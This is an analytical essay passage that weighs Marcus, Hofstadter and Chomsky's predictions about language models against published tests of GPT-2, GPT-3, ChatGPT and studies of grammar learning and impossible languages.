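GPT-3 came out four months later, and Marcus and Davis wrote a new set of questions for it. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the questions in August 2020. Marcus and Davis used the results in an article for *MIT Technology Review*, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), and published every answer separately.

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list 157 tests. Summers-Stay ran about 80 different prompts, nearly all of them at two temperature settings. At temperature 0, a model always continues with the word it rates most probable, so it gives the same answer every time. At temperature 0.7, it picks words at random but favours the probable ones, so its answers vary. Marcus and Davis graded 71 of the answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

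Many of the failures were plain mistakes. In one prompt, the narrator pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. Other failing grades were matters of taste. Marcus and Davis gave a failing grade to a story in which a diner without a spoon asks a neighbour to share one, arguing that nobody does that in a restaurant.

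Marcus and Davis call their own totals "essentially meaningless". They wrote the questions to be hard for the technology of the day. They also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every question the game answered reasonably. They did not count how many they dropped. The 45% success rate therefore does not measure how often GPT-3 would answer an ordinary common-sense question correctly.

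The screening does make the successes informative, however. AI Dungeon, a game that ran on GPT-3, had got every question on the list wrong, yet GPT-3 itself answered nearly half of them acceptably. The game may have used a different version of the model, and its settings probably favoured inventive stories over correct ones. But the outcome often changed between two runs of the same prompt on the same model. When the prompt put a child's mother in Barcelona and the father in Tokyo at the time of the birth, GPT-3 wrote that the child was born in Barcelona at temperature 0 and in Tokyo at the other setting.

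### Alexander's retests

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that such lists go out of date. He described a cycle in which a critic finds simple tasks that a new model fails, a company builds a bigger model that does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. He tried nine of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts on the latest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly it was graded. It now gave three trophies, four cookies and Greek for Mykonos. Alexander also tried a similar question alongside each one to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign of this. He then retried six prompts that the 2020 model had failed and scored the new one at 4.5 out of 6. He advised anyone who disliked an AI's performance to wait a year or two.

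Alexander thought some of the remaining errors were reasonable. Given a sentence about someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and speaks a language fluently, the model filled in Spanish. Native English speakers seldom tell each other that they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a plausible way to complete the sentence. When Alexander asked instead for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English.

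Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, answered by running the whole set again on the new version.

| | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

They agreed that the 2022 model wandered off the subject less and made subtler mistakes. Under strict grading, though, they found only a slight improvement, and a difference of five points between samples of this size could easily be chance. The model still made clear errors. Given a prompt describing a photograph that shows both Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928, it continued that someone must have taken the photograph no earlier than 1928, when in fact nobody could have taken it.

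Davis and Marcus also objected that Alexander retested only the prompts GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. GPT-3 did get worse on at least one question, which asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six had left and three had joined. It correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

The objection is sound, and it matters most when a model's answers vary from run to run. A model that gets each question right half the time will correct about three of six failures when asked again. Alexander's 4.5 out of 6 is therefore weak evidence of progress over the 2020 model. His GPT-2 retest is stronger evidence, because a model that is right about a fifth of the time would correct only about two of nine by luck. The objection also applies to the 2020 list, because Marcus and Davis kept only the questions that AI Dungeon got wrong.

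Marcus replied to Alexander too, and Alexander's next post on the subject, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, quotes him agreeing that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had risen, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But Marcus saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He also complained that Alexander had made him say the failures "prove" the method is doomed, when he regards them only as evidence. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 228*, Marcus put the chance of reaching full artificial general intelligence without a change of paradigm at 10%, while Alexander put it at 40%. Marcus put the chance of reaching it without some kind of symbol manipulation at 20%, and Alexander put it at 66%.

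The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, because he thought huge training sets could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. He added that even if the blunders stopped, this would not show that human language works like a GPT or that the programs were approaching general intelligence. His forecast about blunders can be checked, but given this caveat, its failure would not count against his theory.

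Alexander's own bet, with a commenter called Vitor, was on the related question of whether image generators would learn to draw a described scene with every item in its place. Alexander announced in July 2025 that he had won. His win supports his general view that such faults disappear as models get larger, but it doesn't settle anything about the GPT-3 list.

The June 2022 run appears to be the latest full run published. Critics of Marcus have since reported that GPT-4, released in 2023, gets most of the list right, but they gave no graded tally. A rerun on a model from 2025 or 2026 would be hard to interpret, because the questions and correct answers have been on the web for years. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination from test questions rose sharply within a single month and has spread from post-training to base models.

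New questions avoid that problem, and models still get some of them wrong. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) studies whether models take account of constraints that a question leaves unstated. It cites a test of 53 leading models on a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is the wrong answer because the car has to get there too.

The verdict on Marcus's list is Narrowed. Later models could keep track of a few trophies or cookies with no more inborn structure than GPT-2 had, so the task did not require inborn structure. OpenAI's instruction training doesn't support the original claim, because it is just more learning. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. The 2022 model still failed 40% of a list that its critics wrote to be hard, and Alexander's own retests contradicted his statement that the next model corrects every example within a year or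 two.

### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Hofstadter's best-known criticism before GPT-3 was about translation, in his January 2018 *Atlantic* essay "The Shallowness of Google Translate". *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) reproduces his first test, about a couple who own everything in pairs: "There's his car and her car, his towels and her towels". In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner, so both cars become *sa voiture* and the distinction between them is lost. A translator has to notice this and find another way to say whose car is whose.

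ArtsJournal's *The Crucial Quality Missing From Google's Translator* quotes a passage in which Hofstadter says that Google Translate lacked "understanding". According to Longreads' *Translation Is Messy* (2018), he blamed a design that swaps words and phrases without looking for their meaning, rather than a lack of data or computing power. A linguist's reply, *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), remarks that Hofstadter was faulting the program for not translating as well as he does. Another critic, in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), thought that he went badly wrong in places but agreed that Google Translate did not usually match even good human translators.

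Hofstadter's criticism of the 2018 program was fair, but his diagnosis has failed, because developers have since greatly improved translation with larger networks and more text. The text-only systems that came close to the best competition entries had no separate component for meaning.

In June 2022 Hofstadter turned to GPT-3. In an article for *The Economist*, he reported questions that he and a friend had put to it. They asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 gave a date in October 2016. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it gave a time. Hofstadter saw a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the fluent surface. A person who knew what a country and a bridge are would have rejected the first question. (The second has a sensible answer. A man once walked to England through the Channel Tunnel in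 about 11 hours, and the British authorities prosecuted him.)

Gwern Branwen and others replied that the prompt had made nonsense answers likely. In most question-and-answer texts, the person answering doesn't dispute the questions, and a model that continues such a text will tend not to either. Once GPT-3 had given one silly answer, that answer became part of the text it was continuing, which made another silly answer more likely. The remedy was to tell GPT-3 at the start that some of the questions might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real".

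Readers tried this and got mixed results. GPT-3 dismissed a question about how a poppycock can reveal its inner confabulation, and it correctly dated the telephone to 1876. But it also replied "yo be real" to sensible questions it probably could not answer, such as the size of the house where the nineteenth-century American writer Lysander Spooner grew up. Another user had GPT-3 generate 20 answers to each question and keep the most likely one. With this method, GPT-3 said there was no record of the size of Spooner's house, but it dismissed a question about whether ten elephants would fit in a Tesla, which it had earlier answered "No". A third version of the instruction allowed "don't know" as a reply. GPT-3 gave that reply when asked how many chromosomes a ginkgo cell has, a question it had previously answered wrongly. But it also said that African and Indonesian coelacanths can interbreed,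 though nobody knows whether they can.

One reader defended Hofstadter with an argument about probability. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model should start out very doubtful that any particular question is nonsense. If it starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000, it needs evidence that favours nonsense by a factor of about 40,000 to become 80% sure, and perhaps only a firm grasp of what countries and bridges are could supply that. The instruction might raise the starting probability to 1 in 3, and then a factor of 8 is enough. The model could get that much evidence from the fact that the words "transport" and "Egypt" rarely appear together. On this view, the instruction made the test much easier, and passing it showed less than Hofstadter's critics thought.

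This is a good argument against treating the "yo be real" results as proof of understanding. But Hofstadter's original inference still fails, because a system can know that a question is absurd and play along anyway, as a novelist does when writing a foolish character.

Marcus's cookie problem had already raised the same difficulty. In 2020 a user had GPT-3 answer as the physicist Stephen Hawking. It correctly answered two when asked about two plates with one cookie on each, but answered eight when asked about three plates. Another user asked about four plates with two cookies on each and needed 20 attempts to get a correct answer. A third presented the problem as "Exercise 11" from a textbook and reported getting the right answer.

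Branwen concluded that sampling a model's answers can show that it has some knowledge but not that it lacks it, because there may always be a better prompt. This is right about failures, but a success is good evidence of ability only where a lucky guess is unlikely, as with three-digit addition. A program that picked a number from one to ten at random would have an 88% chance of giving the right number of cookies at least once in 20 attempts.

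A single correct answer is also poor evidence of reliability, since a model that is right only half the time has an even chance of giving one. To show with 95% confidence that a model answers a type of question correctly at least 95% of the time, a tester would need 59 correct answers in a row. Hofstadter's questions and the replies to them fall far short of that. Marcus and Davis took a step towards it by testing each prompt at two settings.

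The verdict on Hofstadter's 2022 claim is Narrowed. He correctly described how GPT-3 answered when the prompt didn't suggest that it could reject a question. He was wrong to treat this as a sign that GPT-3 had no understanding behind its answers, since a one-line instruction changed how it responded. Six months later, users reported that OpenAI's new ChatGPT handled his examples without such an instruction. ChatGPT was also trained on human feedback, so its success doesn't show what text prediction alone can do.

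### Hofstadter's change of mind

In June 2023, Hofstadter told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, who interviewed him for *Doug Hofstadter*, that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He had once thought it would take hundreds of years for a machine to come anywhere near a human mind, and he had never expected machines to surpass people. He now thought they might do so in five years, or in twenty, and the prospect terrified him. He mentioned the steady improvement in translation as one of the developments that had changed his mind.

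Part of his surprise concerned a specific theoretical expectation. In the networks behind these models, signals pass through the layers in one direction only. Hofstadter had spent his career arguing that minds depend on loops, in which a system represents itself, and he said that he would never have expected deep thinking from a network without them. (The word-by-word writing process does supply a loop of a kind, since each new word becomes part of the next input, as readers of the interview pointed out.)

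He also rejected the view that everything such systems produce is meaningless, calling it "a misleading and misled opinion". He had argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that symbols acquire meaning when they track things in the world systematically and consistently. His own sentence-writing program from the 1960s chose words at random, so its words meant nothing. Chatbots still produced nonsense, including a supposed proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, though 3 × 1 + 1 is 4. But most of what they wrote held together, and he felt that he had to start assigning meaning to it. Hofstadter could change his mind when the output improved because his definition of meaning depends on how a system uses words, whereas Bender and Koller's depends on what the system was trained on.

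Hofstadter's reversal was less sudden than it looked. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post about the interview, Branwen writes that Hofstadter had been making similar remarks in private since at least 2014. That year he told a room of about 20 Google engineers that he was "terrified" of what their field was doing. So when he publicly mocked GPT-3 in 2022, he already feared that the approach might succeed.

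Hofstadter still did not trust the programs. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him as writing that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience of the world outside text as perfectly reliable authorities on that world.

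## Learning grammar from text: Chomsky and the poverty of the stimulus

Marcus and Hofstadter tested what language models knew about the world, but Chomsky's objection concerns grammar and predates chatbots by decades. He argues that children hear too little to learn their grammar without inborn help. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, where the stimulus is the sentences a learner hears. If he is right, a machine that starts without that help should fail to learn grammar from the same input.

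### Turning a statement into a question

The best-known example is about forming questions. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who had heard only short sentences like this could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence, or that it is to move the "is" of the main clause. Both rules give "Is the dog hungry?"

The rules produce different questions when the subject of the sentence contains a relative clause, as in "The dog that is barking is hungry." Moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker would say. Moving the "is" of the main clause gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" The first rule looks simpler because the child only has to go through the words in order, while the second requires grouping them into phrases. Children nevertheless settle on the second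 rule, and Chomsky has argued since 1971 that they hear too few sentences like this one to have learned it by listening.

The weak point of the argument is its claim about what children hear. *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) explains why this claim is hard to check. Linguists can search transcripts for sentences like the one about the barking dog, but the search can't show whether a child could learn the rule from what they hear. A good learner might get the rule from indirect evidence, and a poor one might treat the few relevant sentences as noise. Researchers need a learner with no bias towards the right answer that they can train on a known body of text and then test. Neural networks come closer to this than anything before them.

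Neural networks have had mixed results in learning how to form questions. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 experiment by McCoy, Frank and Linzen, who trained networks to turn statements into questions and found that they learned the wrong rule. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on the same artificial data, but with ordinary next-word prediction, and these networks learned the right rule. But when Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on about 9 million words of real speech to children, the networks favoured the first "is". A general-purpose network can therefore learn the structural rule, but there is no good evidence that it would learn it from what a child hears.

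### Colorless green ideas

In 1957, Chomsky made the broader claim that "any statistical model" would reject "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal equally. This is true of a model that only counts the word sequences it has seen and gives all others a probability of zero.

A statistical model can also estimate the probability of word combinations that don't appear in its training text. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested Chomsky's pair of sentences on a model that had learned from newspaper text to sort words into a small number of classes. Such a model can estimate the probability of "green ideas" without having been trained on that phrase, because words like "green" often come before words like "ideas". Pereira's model gave Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one, although it used only neighbouring words and was far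 simpler than any modern language model.

In 2018 Gulordava and colleagues tested neural networks on longer nonsense sentences of the same type. The networks still predicted whether a distant verb should be singular or plural, and they did not do much worse than people. (Trying Chomsky's original pair on a current model would be pointless, because linguists have quoted it so often.)

The verdict on the 1957 claim is Failed. Chomsky was still right that being grammatical is not the same as being probable, as GPT-2's preference for "Snails died the old" showed. Lan and colleagues give the example of "splat", a grammatical but very unlikely way to end a sentence about John wanting to eat a freshly made something.

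### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) made a more specific prediction in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay published in the *New York Times* on 8 March 2023. "John is too stubborn to talk" means that John won't talk, but adding "to" at the end makes it mean that other people can't reason with him. Chomsky and his coauthors wrote that programs like ChatGPT "may well predict, incorrectly" that the longer sentence means John will not talk to someone or other.

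They based this on an analogy that a pattern-matching program might draw. "John ate" means that John ate something, so it is short for sentences like "John ate an apple". The program might therefore take "John is too stubborn to talk to" as short for "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill". They added that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data".

The essay includes a conversation with ChatGPT about the ethics of making Mars habitable, but it doesn't test ChatGPT on the sentence about John. A reader tried the sentence 37 minutes after a discussion of the essay opened on the community website MetaFilter, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT replied that John is unwilling to listen to others and that his stubbornness makes it difficult to communicate with him, which is the correct reading.

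One answer is weak evidence, since there were only two readings to choose from and ChatGPT's answers vary. Marcus made a similar argument in defense of the essay in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, writing that "single examples prove little" with such an unreliable system. He admitted that this also applied to the essay's own examples. He added that a broken clock is right twice a day without understanding time, so a correct answer does not show how a program reached it.

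Asking a 2026 chatbot about John would show little, because the essay and its explanation have been on the web for more than three years. New sentences of the same form would make a better test. A tester could ask who is waiting in "Maria is too busy to wait for", then repeat the question with many different adjectives, verbs and names.

The verdict is Failed, because ChatGPT, the program the essay named, gave the right reading on the day of publication. The words "may well" made the prediction tentative, but the essay also described how the error would arise, and ChatGPT's answer did not follow the analogy with "John ate".

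In a reply to his critics that he emailed to Marcus, Chomsky wrote that any improvement in the programs' English "only reveals more clearly their fundamental and irremediable flaws", because the programs would improve just as much on languages that no human could learn. If so, no performance in English could count in a model's favour, which makes his claim untestable on English alone. But researchers can test whether models do learn those languages as easily as real ones.

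### Asking the model or comparing probabilities

Researchers also disagree about how to test whether a model knows a rule. One way is to ask it whether sentences are grammatical. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) wrote or collected 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight points of grammar. For each sentence, they asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", and repeated every question ten times.

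The models' answers were right 57.2% of the time, a little better than chance. Their accuracy was low mainly because they said yes to 74.7% of the questions. The version of GPT-3 that said yes most often, 89.1% of the time, was nearly always right about the grammatical sentences and nearly always wrong about the ungrammatical ones. When a question was repeated, the models changed their answer about a fifth of the time. Eighty English speakers did the same task. They were not significantly better than the models on the grammatical sentences, but were far better on the ungrammatical ones.

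Futrell and Mahowald object that this is the wrong test of grammatical knowledge, because speaking correctly and commenting on a sentence are different skills. Many linguists describe what a speaker knows as a formal set of rules, and a set of rules can't answer questions about itself either. On this view, a tester should instead compare the probabilities a model assigns, as in the test on "The keys to the cabinet".

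In 2024 Hu, Mahowald and colleagues applied this method to Dentella's sentences. They reported high accuracy and found that the models' probabilities matched some of the finer variation in how people judged the sentences. Even GPT-2, which is older and much smaller than the models Dentella's team questioned, does well by this method at choosing between "is" and "are" when another noun stands between the subject and the verb. In results Futrell and Mahowald present, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time after a plural subject and 79% of the time after a singular one. People producing the verb themselves get it right 85% of the time.

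Part of this contrast comes from the choice of rule. Dentella and colleagues found the models better than chance at rejecting ungrammatical sentences on only one of the eight points, verb agreement. Probabilities can also overstate a model's knowledge of grammar. A program that only counts short word sequences scores fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a standard collection of sentence pairs, so a good score may reflect common phrases instead.

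The linguist Roni Katzir makes a more basic objection in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023). He argues that these models have no notion of grammar apart from likelihood. He gave GPT-4 the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. GPT-4 chose "are", which is a common word but ungrammatical here because the subject, "the little duck", is singular.

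He also argues that when a person gets lost in a complicated sentence, more time often helps, because the person knows the rules and has only run out of memory. When he asked GPT-3.5 to think longer about a mouse, a cat and a dog in nested clauses, it did no better. He concluded that a model's mistakes always come from faulty knowledge. This may have been true of the chatbots of 2023, but it is hard to defend now. GPT-5.6 Sol was about twice as accurate at predicting the output of programs when it could write out more reasoning first. That test used programs, not sentences, but it shows that extra working time can improve a model's answers, as it can a person's.

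Whether to measure a model's probabilities or ask for its judgments depends on the claim being tested. A pure language model isn't trained to answer questions about grammar, so its probabilities are the only fair evidence of what it learned from text. Someone who wants a chatbot to correct an essay needs to know whether its stated judgments are accurate, and in early 2023 they weren't.

### Gaps that need a second gap

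Katzir's best case concerns a rule that the linguist John Ross described in 1967. English speakers can say "the woman that Mary met and that John wrote about". Each half has a gap where "the woman" would normally stand, after "met" and after "about". Filling only the second gap, as in "the woman that Mary met and that John wrote about his plans", makes the phrase ungrammatical. Katzir gave GPT-4 a longer pair of this kind and asked which sentence was better. It chose the ungrammatical one, saying it was clearer and more informative. GPT-4 may have been judging style, since Katzir had not asked about grammar. He offers the exchange only as an illustration.

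Lan and colleagues properly tested this rule and a stranger one, using probabilities. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" belongs in the gap after "with". English speakers reject such a gap in some places, including inside the subject of a clause, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon", where the gap follows "talking to". But they accept "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", which has a second gap after "annoy" that refers to the same person. Linguists call the first gap parasitic, because it depends on the second. Many readers will need a moment to see that this sentence is grammatical, and children must hear very few like it.

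Lan's team used seven models trained on very different amounts of text. To compare these amounts with a child's exposure to language, they assumed that a child hears about 30,000 words a day.

| Model | Training text, in tokens | Equivalent listening time |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks trained on speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| Two networks trained on English Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
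| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
| GPT-3 (a later version with some post-training) | 114 billion | 10,300 years |
| GPT-J, an openly available model | 402 billion | 36,540 years |

They generated thousands of sentences from templates and compared the probabilities each model gave to a correct and an incorrect next word, such as "soon" and "you" after "annoy". On parasitic gaps, GPT-3 gave the correct word the higher probability in 40.9% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 18.1%. On Ross's rule, GPT-3 reached 71.6%, and no other model passed 30.1%.

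This comparison is a strict test because "you" is a very common word after "annoy". A model could have learned that "who" calls for a gap and still rate "you" as more likely. Lan's team therefore also used a comparison from Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, who had concluded that networks do learn how such gaps behave. It adds matching sentences without "who", such as "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon", where "you" is correct. The model passes if adding "who" shifts its probabilities towards the gap.

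Under this more lenient measure, GPT-3 and GPT-J did well on both rules, GPT-2 stayed below 80%, and the networks trained on about as many words as a child might hear did much worse. The lenient measure seems fairer, but it can overstate what a model has learned. Lan and colleagues point out that a model could pass simply by associating "who" with "soon" anywhere in a sentence.

They then asked whether the smaller networks failed because they learn badly or because their text contained too little evidence. They added a few hundred artificial sentences with the relevant gaps to the Wikipedia text and retrained one of the networks. The added sentences followed different templates from the test sentences, though both began with "I know who".

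| Test | Wikipedia alone | Wikipedia with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, direct comparison | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, lenient measure | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Ross's rule, direct comparison | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Ross's rule, lenient measure | 56.7% | 97.2% |

Lan and colleagues take this as tentative support for Chomsky's argument. They reason that because the network improved on the enriched text, the original text probably had too little evidence of the rule, and people who learn it must bring something of their own. The inference is reasonable, but they trained the network on the enriched text only once, and a better learner might find indirect evidence in Wikipedia that this one missed. The result also counts against the idea that such rules can't be learned by predicting text, since a few hundred good examples among 90 million tokens made a large difference to a network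 with no built-in grammar.

The verdict on the claim that text-trained networks will not acquire such constraints is Narrowed. The *New York Times* essay said that big data was not enough, but the two models trained on the most text did well on the lenient measure. Katzir had already taken a narrower position in 2023. He wrote that the knowledge could in principle be learned from data, and that nothing would change if the next GPT managed it, because his point was about what people and models learn from comparable amounts of language. Testing this claim about learning efficiency requires models trained on no more language than a child hears.

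### Learning from a child's share of language

Warstadt and colleagues launched the BabyLM challenge in 2023 to gather such evidence. Teams compete to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. At Lan's rate of conversion, 100 million words is about nine years of listening and 10 million is about eleven months. On the organisers' tests, which included pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the winning entries in the first round beat models trained on trillions of words. They used a better-designed general-purpose network with no grammar built in. Many other teams tried giving their models simpler material first, as a parent might, but this mostly didn't help.

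So a child's share of text is enough for a network to learn much of English grammar, but this doesn't show that it is enough to learn all of it. A high average on a broad test can hide failures on rare constructions, and the two Wikipedia networks in Lan's study, trained on eight years' worth of text, failed on parasitic gaps. Their training text also lacks the tone of voice, gestures and objects to point at that children learn from, but its sentences are longer and more varied than those most toddlers hear.

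Languages other than English give the critics stronger evidence. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Ármannsson and colleagues describe a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. Ármannsson and colleagues also tested some of the strongest models available in 2024. The best was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Children seem to master the pattern from no more than about 20 million words, whereas the largest online collection of Icelandic text has 2.6 billion, about 130 times as many. Unlike parasitic gaps, the pattern is common in everyday Icelandic, so rarity can't explain the models' failure, but their English-heavy training might.

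In another commentary, the linguists Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt discuss how learning one construction affects knowledge of another. Howitt's team gave a model extra training on sentences such as "It was syntax that the humans needed". The model learned where gaps are forbidden in those sentences, but it stopped following the same restriction in sentences like "Syntax is easy to ignore". English speakers apply the restriction to both. Lidz and Howitt also point out that infants learn language in a known order. For example, they understand which words go with a verb by 15 or 16 months, and the more distant links in questions a few months later. A finished language model does not explain that order, as a theory of how children learn should.

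Futrell and Mahowald agree that models need far more text than children, that the two progress in different ways, and that a form of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument therefore survives. But they disagree with Katzir about what follows. Katzir argues that a model that learns such different things from the same amount of language must have learning biases so different from ours that it is useless as a theory of the human mind. He says that adding the right biases by hand would not help, because the explanation would then come from linguistic theory.

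Futrell and Mahowald reply that, however much data the models needed, their success shows that a learner doesn't logically need a restricted set of possible rules. Linguists and statisticians had both believed it did, since an unrestricted learner would memorise its examples and fail on new ones. In the late 2010s researchers found that as networks grow, their errors on new data first fall and then rise, as that view predicts, but fall again in still larger networks. Very flexible networks seem to have a soft preference for simple patterns, which can take the place of a hard limit on the rules they can learn. Children may still have inborn grammatical constraints, but the fact that they generalise correctly no longer proves it.

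They also doubt that grammar is what the models lack. Researchers have built networks that analyse each sentence into a tree of phrases, as linguists do. These networks need somewhat less text and generalise more like people, but they remain far behind children. If models learned slowly mainly because they lacked grammatical structure, supplying it should have helped more. A defender of innate grammar can reply that engineers built in the wrong structure. The most convincing support for that reply would be a working system with the right structure that learned what a child learns from 10 million words of ordinary speech, and formal linguists have not yet produced one.

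## Whether models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones

In the essay that predicted the mistake about stubborn John, Chomsky and colleagues also made the much broader claim that ChatGPT and similar programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". As evidence, they linked to one 2020 experiment, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on altered English, some of it reversed. The networks still learned to match verbs to their subjects. This was weak support for a claim about every impossible language, and ChatGPT runs on a different kind of network, a transformer. Several teams have since tested the claim on transformers.

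### Rules that count words

An impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the ordinary way. The usual example has a rule that counts words, such as a version of English in which "not" always comes after the third word. "My sister will come" would become "My sister will not come", which sounds fine, but "My older sister will come" would become "My older sister not will come". Real English puts "not" after "will", which follows the whole subject, however long it is. Linguists have found many rules that depend on phrases in this way, but none that can only be stated by counting.

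In 2003 Musso and colleagues scanned people's brains as they learned rules from a foreign language alongside made-up rules based on counting words. According to *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a defence of Chomsky's position, such experiments show that impossible rules like these inhibit a brain network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language.

If a network can learn any language equally well, its success with English doesn't explain why human languages have the rules they have. Futrell and Mahowald compare this worry to Ptolemy's astronomy. He described the motions of the planets using circles that moved on other circles. With enough circles he could have matched any path, so the good fit didn't explain why the planets move as they do. If a general-purpose network instead has more trouble learning impossible languages, some of what linguists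 attribute to inborn grammar may come from more general features of learning.

### Scrambled and reversed English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test on transformers in *Mission*. They built a set of impossible languages by automatically altering English text. The table shows the main types, with whole words in place of tokens. In the last row, S stands for the singular ending of "cleans", which the rule moves to four words after the verb.

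| Change | Result for "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | any order |
| Fixed shuffle, the same for all sentences of one length | messy his He bookshelf cleans very |
| Local shuffle, in groups of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Even positions first, then odd | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
| Reversal after a marker, R | He cleans R bookshelf messy very his |
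| Full reversal | bookshelf messy very his R cleans He |
| Ending moved by counting | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

Each type had a control. The control for the counting rule put the marker immediately after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

Kallini's team trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, from scratch on each language, using the BabyLM text. They repeated the training five times with different random starting points. At intervals, they measured each model's perplexity on 10,000 new sentences altered in the same way as its training text. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

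English had lower perplexity than any of the shuffled languages throughout training. The random shuffle was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, which were easier when the groups were smaller. The reversed languages were much closer to their control in perplexity, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs.

Because the counting gap was so small, Kallini and colleagues also measured how much probability each model gave the marker at its correct position. The models trained on the control predicted it best. The models trained on counting rules also learned where it belonged, and did better when the rule counted tokens instead of words.

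They then tested how the models chose between the singular and plural markers. They ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its internal values with those from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether it now favoured the plural marker. In all three languages, the models carried the subject's number forward to the position just before the marker, and the control models learned to do this sooner. So GPT-2 can learn a counting rule, though it learns the ordinary one faster.

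### Too complicated for any learner?

Bowers and Mitchell, in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the hardest of these languages have no bearing on Chomsky's claim, because a random shuffle has no order to learn and a fixed shuffle has a different arbitrary order for each sentence length. With a fixed shuffle, the model has to learn many languages instead of one, which any theory would predict is harder. They also cite a mathematical result showing that any learner that does well on one kind of data must do badly on another.

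Bowers and Mitchell are right about the random shuffle. Ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders, and a model can't tell from the text which one to expect. But the fixed shuffle can be undone, so the shuffled text contains exactly as much information as the original, and an ideal predictor would do equally well on both. GPT-2's trouble with it therefore reflects a real limit on what the model learns easily. Bowers and Mitchell can reasonably reply that this limit has little to do with grammar, but they would then be abandoning the essay's claim that such programs were "by design, unlimited" in what they could learn.

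They also wrote that Kallini's team found only two impossible languages harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald, both on that team, call this a mischaracterisation because every altered language was harder. But the gaps were small for the reversed and counting languages, which are closest to what linguists usually mean by impossible.

### Counting or distance

In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), the linguist Tim Hunter identified a more serious problem with the counting test. The control puts the marker right next to the verb, while the impossible language puts it four words away, so the model may have struggled with the distance rather than the counting. Human languages often link distant words, such as "keys" and "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", but these links depend on phrases rather than word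 counts.

A fair test would compare two rules that both put the marker at a distance. Hunter suggests placing it at the end of the phrase that follows the verb:

| Counting rule | Phrase rule |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |

If models learned the phrase rule more easily, they would share the preference that linguists attribute to people. Hunter makes no prediction about the result. The test is difficult to build because a program would have to find the end of the right phrase in millions of sentences, and linguists disagree about where some phrases end.

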